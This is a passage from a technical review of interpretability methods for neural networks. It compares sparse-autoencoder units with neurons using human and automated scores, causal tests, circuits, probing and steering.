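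The intrusion test checks only a unit's top four words and does not ask anyone to label the unit. A unit whose top four words are all animals passes even if it also responds, more weakly, to a hundred unrelated words. A unit that responds to just one word would be easy to label but could not pass, because it has no other top words. More interpretable units can also be less useful. With 2,000 or more units, SPINE became more interpretable but did much worse on practical tasks such as classifying text.

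### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a similar test on two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 481 participants. In each trial, the right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, and the left side showed nine that activated it weakly. The participant then decided which of two new images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would score 50%. Each participant did this for 40 units, either all neurons or all dictionary elements.

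Colin and colleagues learned the dictionary elements with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activity by adding non-negative amounts of non-negative elements. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learned ten elements from the whole layer's activity on those images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest.

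Participants could sometimes find the answer without noticing the pattern. For example, if the weakly activating images and one of the new images showed monkeys, the other new image was probably right. In later experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories of the weakly activating images to those of the strongly activating ones as closely as they could.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
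|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and matching the categories widened the gap for ResNet50. With the same allowance for guessing as before, the middle row means that about 70% of elements and 52% of neurons are readable. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that matching had only partly solved the problem.

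The choice of units also changed how the two networks compared. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally readable when participants judged neurons, but ResNet50 was more readable when they judged dictionary elements. ResNet50's elements were spread over more neurons, as expected if the network had more superposition.

This is the strongest evidence from human participants that dictionary elements are easier to interpret than neurons, but the way the researchers chose the elements limits what it shows. They sampled neurons broadly from the network, but each element was the most prominent of ten fitted to the images that most strongly activated one neuron. The result shows that part of a neuron's response is usually clearer than the whole response, but not that a typical element is interpretable in a dictionary learned from all of a layer's activity. Colin and colleagues leave that question to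 future work.

### The language-model comparisons of 2023

Two studies from 2023 persuaded many researchers that sparse autoencoders find readable units in language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, relied on an automated test that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Record the unit's activation on every token of up to 50,000 passages, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
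2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 passages that activate the unit most, with the activations marked, and ask it to describe what the unit responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten new passages, five that strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score.

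Cunningham and colleagues applied this test to 150 units from each of several methods on Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the early layers, the SAE's units scored much higher than random directions, principal components and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as independent as possible. By layer 4 the SAE did about as well as ICA, and in the final layer it was hardly better than any alternative. In the image networks, by contrast, dictionary elements became more readable with depth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late units in a language model may be harder to describe from their inputs because their effect on the output explains them better.

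They also compared the SAE's units with the model's own coordinates, but these were a weak baseline. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and found its coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

Even the SAE's scores were modest. The first five units in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring description was of a unit that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The score measures how predictable a unit is, so a description that lists unrelated triggers can score highly even though the unit is polysemantic.

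In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 units on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, and compared the units with the neurons. One of the researchers rated a mixture of the two without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis about each one, then rated how well the hypothesis fitted examples from different parts of its activation range, from barely active to maximally active. The rating also took account of his confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and whether it matched the tokens that the unit or neuron made more likely.

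One rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 units and neurons. The SAE's units had a median score of 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it comes from a single rater on the team that built the autoencoder, and from a tiny model.

Anthropic's language model Claude also predicted activations better for units than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used a description of a unit or neuron to judge whether it made a given next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful supporting evidence because the autoencoder's training never used the output of the model being studied.

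These scores are now weaker evidence, because in later work baselines with random elements or random networks scored nearly as well. Bricken and colleagues had already fitted an autoencoder to a copy of their model with shuffled weights. They found many units for single words, and others they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code. Someone who examines the units carefully may therefore notice a difference between trained and random networks that an automated score misses.

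The scoring task has changed too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a description and then predicts which of $M$ new text sequences activate the unit. If $y_m$ is 1 when the unit is active in sequence $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_m$ is the prediction, the score is

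$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m]$$

This is the fraction of predictions that are right. It is simpler than a correlation, but it ignores how strongly the unit responds.

### What a good score can hide

A unit's top examples may make it look more selective than it is. One of Bricken and colleagues' units responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text. When the unit's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Over the whole range of activation, the figure is 81%.

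Bricken and colleagues say that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the same way, so they sampled the whole range of activations. They also note that strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so mistakes about weak responses matter less. But a unit with many weak responses to unrelated text may point slightly away from the feature it appears to represent.

A description can also be too broad, and tests with randomly chosen negative examples rarely reveal this. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of pictures and Labradors in 3%, and a language model describes a unit that responds only to Labradors as a unit for dogs. If half the test pictures activate the unit and the rest are a random sample of those that don't, only about 7% of the negative examples show another kind of dog. The description incorrectly predicts that those pictures will activate the unit, but it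 is right about all the others, so it scores about 96%.

The same arithmetic helps explain why automated scores barely reflect absorption. Suppose a "dog" unit responds to every dog except Labradors. Only 3 in 93 of its negative examples show a Labrador, so the description "dogs" still scores about 98%. To catch either error, a tester has to choose negative examples that fit the description but do not activate the unit. The Arabic unit has gaps of this kind. It missed several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which activated a different unit instead.

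The correlation scores that Cunningham and colleagues used are also hard to compare between units with different patterns of activity. Suppose a unit's activation averages 9 across all tokens in the five strong passages and 1 in the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A description that identifies the subject of the strong passages, but not which words matter, gives a correlation of 0.97. Suppose a sparser unit has an activation of 8 on four tokens in each strong passage and zero elsewhere. An equally vague description gives only 0.18. This flaw lowers the scores of sparse units, so it cannot explain why they did better.

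### Giving more weight to the units that are used most

Most studies report the average score over a sample of units, weighting every unit equally. In a dictionary of 16,000 units, ten units make up only 0.06% of such an average. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the ten most frequently active units carry a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. A poor label on one of these units would affect much more of the explanations that use the dictionary than the unit's weight in the average suggests.

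They call a unit's mean share of the activation its dominance. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, its dominance is

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

For example, if three units have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on an input, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Zhang and Wang rank all the units in a dictionary by dominance, divide them into four equal groups and sample from each.

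Zhang and Wang also changed the prediction task. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000, a yes-or-no test on random text may contain no positive examples, and a judge who always answers "no" then gets full marks regardless of the description. In the new task, a language model receives the description and three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the unit's activations, and has to put them in order. Guessing succeeds one time in six. Zhang and Wang checked the test on 80 artificial units, writing a wrong description of each that swapped the middle and high levels. Their test scored the right description higher for all 80 units. The older test, based on predicting the size of activations, did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for 22 at most.

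Across more than 600 autoencoders, the language model ordered the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of units and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was largest for BatchTopK and top-k autoencoders, between five and six percentage points. It was not significant for JumpReLU autoencoders or for gated ones, which use a separate set of weights to determine whether a unit is active. Zhang and Wang think this may be because the versions they tested had many active units.

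The effect is real but small on average. Even if the most dominant quarter of units carried all the activation, weighting by dominance would lower the overall score only from about 63.5% to 61.8%. A few very dominant units could still score far below their group's average. Zhang and Wang describe dominant units as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a unit's share of the SAE's activation, not its effect on the model's output.

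Dominant units were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two units as redundant if the cosine between their dictionary elements was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, units in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active unit. Some redundant units rarely fire together. In one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one unit responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their elements have a cosine of 0.74, but the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and they fired together only seven times. Accurate descriptions of when each unit fires would not reveal that both add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction.

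### Bad units and bad descriptions

A low automated score may mean that a unit responds to nothing coherent, or that the language model failed to identify what the unit responds to. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool to help people tell these cases apart. They applied it to an autoencoder with 16,384 units for the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each unit, the tool shows 20 examples from across the activation range, descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description.

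Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours judging units. A classifier then extended each person's judgements to the whole dictionary. The ranges below cover the three results.

| Diagnosis | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Description matches the unit | 45–51% |
| Unit has no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording or context | 5–9% |
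| Two units divide one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

By this count, most failures come from the units, and better descriptions would fix only a small fraction of them. The percentages are rough, because each researcher gave a final diagnosis to only about 100 units directly. On 233 units that one of the tool's developers labelled with help from a language model, the classifier's labels had F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29, averaged over the categories, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' direct labels. The direct labels still support the same conclusion. Between them, the three researchers diagnosed 61 incoherent units and 20 missed patterns, although the tool had steered them towards ambiguous cases.

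Automated scores were not a good substitute for these judgements. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced the researchers' judgements with thresholds on the scores and on the similarity between elements, the thresholds classed 58% of the incoherent units as being well explained.

People also make mistakes, especially when a description influences how they look at the examples. One researcher read that a unit stood for "missing", looked for that idea in the examples, and rejected the description because few matched. On a second look, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Some units in the incoherent group may also have a pattern that nobody spotted in 20 examples.

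People can't see some errors when they judge one unit at a time. One unit in this dictionary fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own unit. Each unit looks coherent by itself, so a researcher noticed the gap only after comparing the two units' examples.

### Whether competition, sparsity or decorrelation explains the scores

All these comparisons favour sparse or dictionary-based units over the neurons or dense vectors they replace, but each changes several properties at once. SPINE differs from GloVe in sparsity, non-negative activations, number of units and tuning. The dictionary elements in the image networks differ from neurons in their directions and how the researchers selected them. We cannot tell from either comparison which difference produced the higher scores.

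Decorrelation alone is clearly not enough to make units interpretable. Principal components have uncorrelated activations and perpendicular elements, yet they scored lower than SAE units in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. Making SAE elements less similar, as OrtSAE does, did not noticeably raise automated scores, though the scores may not reflect the improvement.

The case for sparsity is better. ICA did best among the alternatives that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and it tends to find directions with the sharply peaked, heavy-tailed activations typical of sparse codes. Top-k autoencoders with 32 active units also scored higher than those with 128, and little else differed between them. But sparsity is a poor predictor of which units are readable. Cunningham and colleagues report correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 between a unit's score and the kurtosis and skew of its activations. Even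 the highest would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. A whole code can also be sparse and still mostly unreadable, as SPOWV's is.

An overcomplete dictionary does not seem to be necessary. Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries with fewer units than the layer has dimensions, although these smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activity less accurately. In the image networks, ten elements per neuron were enough to improve on neurons.

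The evidence for competition is weakest. The 2023 autoencoders had no competition during encoding, but their units were much more readable than neurons, so the improvement does not depend on competition. Non-negative matrix factorisation fits its activations jointly, so its elements compete to account for the input, but Colin and colleagues did not compare it with a version without joint fitting.

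Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, an extreme form of competition. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model splits its probability between only two tokens in every context, and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two contexts.

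Bricken and colleagues argue that autoencoders need not have this problem, because they minimise squared error instead of the loss used to train language models. But the example of dogs and leashes shows that squared error can also favour mixed units when too few units are allowed to be active at once, so forcing units to compete harder can make them less readable.

To separate the effects of competition, sparsity and decorrelation, researchers would have to train codes on the same activity, with the same number of units and similar reconstruction error, and change one property at a time. Raters who did not know which code a unit came from would then judge examples from its whole activation range, along with examples that fit its description but do not activate it. O'Neill and colleagues came closest to testing competition this way when they compared the LCA with an ordinary SAE on GPT-2,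 but their LCA was too poorly trained for the result to be conclusive.

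## Testing whether a unit accounts for what the network does

A precise description of when a unit fires doesn't establish whether the unit affects what the network does. An SAE is trained to reconstruct a layer's activity, regardless of what later layers do with that activity. Zhang and Wang therefore describe their criteria for a good dictionary, such as one concept per unit and few active units per input, as necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

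A small example shows how far reconstruction and use can come apart. Suppose a layer's activity $x$ is the sum of the units' contributions and an error $\varepsilon$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and later layers use only the match between $x$ and one direction $r$. The output is then

$$r^\top x = \sum_i a_i\,(r^\top \phi_i) + r^\top \varepsilon$$

One unit has an activation of 10 and an element perpendicular to $r$. Another has an activation of 1 and an element equal to $r$, and both elements have length 1. Removing the first unit adds 100 to the squared reconstruction error and leaves the output unchanged. Removing the second adds 1 to the error but changes the output by 1. If both are equally common and an SAE has room for only one, it will learn the first, which doesn't affect the output. The second becomes part of $\varepsilon$, where it still affects the output but has no label.

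Removing a unit can also change the output even if the network doesn't use the concept the unit represents. Suppose later layers read only a dog's size, while the SAE has a unit for each breed. Removing the "Great Dane" unit changes the output because it removes information about size, and swapping in the unit for another breed of the same size would leave the output unchanged. A convincing test therefore has to rule out other descriptions of the unit that predict the same effect.

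### Explanations fitted afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a finished model with a second one. If the second model reproduced everything the first computes, it would equal the first and make it unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users can't fully trust either model.

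Even perfect agreement on the answers would not show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce much the same scores. The breed units have the same flaw, since they predict the output only because breed is correlated with size.

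The argument supports Kim and colleagues' proposal to build sparse units into the network, because everything computed later depends on them. It counts against most of the work since 2023, in which researchers fit an SAE to an already trained language model and have to troubleshoot both models if the resulting explanation fails.

Rudin's first step is open to doubt, however, because an exact explanation can be worth having. A program's source code and its compiled machine code compute the same thing, yet people would much rather read the source. An SAE also differs from the explanations Rudin criticises, because researchers can put its units back into the network and measure what changes. They can make the description exact by keeping $\varepsilon$ as a term, but then part of the explanation is a vector that nobody can interpret.

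Building interpretable units into a model from the start does not guarantee a readable network either. Softmax linear units were built in this way, and they seem to have made some features easier to read by hiding others.

### Removing and amplifying units

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure a unit's effect by changing its activation and leaving the input alone. They might give a language model the words "The teacher" and record $m$, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then run the model again with one unit's activation set to the value it has for "The teachers". The unit's effect is

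$$m(x \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x)$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the borrowed value. If there is no contrasting input, they set the activation to zero.

Running the model again for every unit would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate each unit's effect on $m$ from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient at the current activation by the change in activation, which fails if the effect has levelled off. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the unit would lower $m$ by 1. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced activations from 0 to 2.7 and multiplying by 3 gives a much closer estimate of 1.2. Marks and colleagues use this slower method because the simple one underestimated effects in the model's early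 layers.

Amplifying a unit, usually called steering, sets its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$ and then adds the reconstruction error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this procedure, which simplifies to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - a_f)\,\phi_f$$

Steering unit $f$ therefore affects the model only through the unit's dictionary element, $\phi_f$. A description of a unit can be accurate about when it fires but wrong about what amplifying it will do, as with the French poetry unit that partly represented the absence of Harry Potter.

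Removing a unit shows whether the network relies on it for a particular input. Amplifying it shows what the unit's direction can cause, perhaps at strengths the network never produces by itself. Neither test proves that the unit matches a real feature, since Korznikov and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder with largely random units did as well on causal editing as a fully trained one.

### Circuits and reconstruction errors

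A circuit is a set of units, usually across several layers, that together produce some behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for the circuits that the small language model Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. They kept the units with large effects, fixed everything else at its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

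Here $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the full model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything fixed at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

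These numbers make the SAE look better than it is, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors. Each error is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested circuits without the errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, although the SAEs' errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activity. As in the example with activations of 10 and 1, a small part of the variance can strongly affect the output.

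Marks and colleagues also interpreted in detail a circuit that handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some units detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and favour matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause in between and help move that information to the end of that clause. This is a plausible account of how the model solves the problem. But they limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

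A more general test replaces a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. This covers everything the SAE loses at that layer, but averaging over tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them. If a concept matters for one token in 1,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002.

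### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues began their most practical test by training a classifier on Pythia-70M's activity to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender, and it learned to use gender.

They found a circuit of 67 units behind the classifier's decisions and, for each one, looked at the text that activated it most and the tokens it made more or less likely. They judged 55 units irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote language associated with women, and set their activations to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50%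 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 units removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

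The retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, even though the retraining used only the original, unbalanced data. The researchers used the balanced labels to find the neurons that contributed most to gender, an advantage the units did not have. They had first tried to choose neurons by inspection, but gave up because essentially none were interpretable.

The researchers used the descriptions to choose which units to remove, and the classifier changed as they expected. This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful. It is weaker evidence that the task needs an SAE, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. However, deleting those words requires someone to already suspect that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting the units could reveal it.

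### Probing against simpler methods

If SAE units are the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than one built from raw activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activity.

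Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses a method for each task using only validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. Picking the best SAE result after seeing the test scores would have exaggerated the probes' value. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without the option. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced, and did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse.

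Irrelevant units explain part of this last failure. In a task to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight units responded to materials for scientific experiments. The probe performed better on the unfamiliar test data when the researchers kept only the unit that a language model ranked as most relevant.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for other tasks.

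In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure when they tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single SAE unit could fit the training data. About 20 units together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

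Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar data than probes on the original activity, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. The results don't show which is true, and Rudin describes this difficulty with using one model to explain another.

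The SAE did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect such problems. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority after this work, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

A linear probe can outperform SAE units even if the network uses those units, because the probe can combine many pieces of information that the network never combines itself. These results are stronger evidence against the usefulness of SAEs than against the units' causal role, which steering tests more directly.

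### Steering and the choice of unit

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making a model's answers include a given concept, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

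Prompting steered the model best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive even with difference-in-means. This method takes the model's average activity on examples with a concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and adds the result to the model's activity to steer it. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept, and language models wrote the responses in them.

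The comparison tested the existing descriptions of SAE units as well as the units themselves, because the concepts came from those descriptions. A wrong description put the SAE at a disadvantage, since it had to produce a concept that its unit did not represent, while the other methods learned that concept from new examples.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that choosing the wrong units explains part of the failure. For each unit, they take the tokens that its dictionary element would favour most if it fed straight into the model's output. The unit's input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates it, and its output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone amplifies the unit. Units with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively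 ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. They tested only single units from the residual stream of Gemma 2 models, so the distinction may not hold as clearly elsewhere.

Jørgensen and Hansen's newer results are the most favourable to SAEs. They labelled units using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for units that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others, required a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each unit, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all units. On several forums, steering with these units scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, had scored in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

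The match with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering on forum topics for which they had already found a good unit. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on Wu and colleagues' concepts, possibly because the topics are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The comparison with prompting is more convincing. When both methods used the new labels, steering closed most of the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Some units therefore cause what their labels describe, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a unit for it.

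Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' findings, but matching units to tags may already remove most of the poor ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparser SAEs were not much better for steering, so lower L0 doesn't by itself make units more useful for controlling the model.

### Networks with few connections

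In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built sparsity into the model, the other route that Rudin's argument suggests. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Sparse activations reduce the number of connections used on any one input, while sparse weights reduce the total number of connections. Suppose 1,000 units in one layer feed 1,000 units in the next, giving a million possible connections. If only ten units in the first layer are active at a time, just 10,000 connections carry a signal on any one input. But other inputs use other connections, and a full account may need all million. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, there are 1,000 connections in total, or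 one per unit on average. A unit may then be active often and still be easy to trace. Gao and colleagues' models keep up to one activation in four, far more than a typical SAE.

Researchers measured interpretability by finding the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient, because the model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average, and necessary, because it did much worse when only the circuit was fixed this way.

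One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early layer computes two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had looked for is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good label is. But they chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and each took a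 researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Models with sparse connections also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given total size, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse, while larger models improved both. Rudin denies that interpretability must reduce accuracy, but her evidence comes mainly from data that already consist of meaningful variables. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

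Researchers have tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose code is the sparse model's activity. An explanation that relies on bridges is therefore still fitted to a finished model, and researchers have to test how faithful the translation is.
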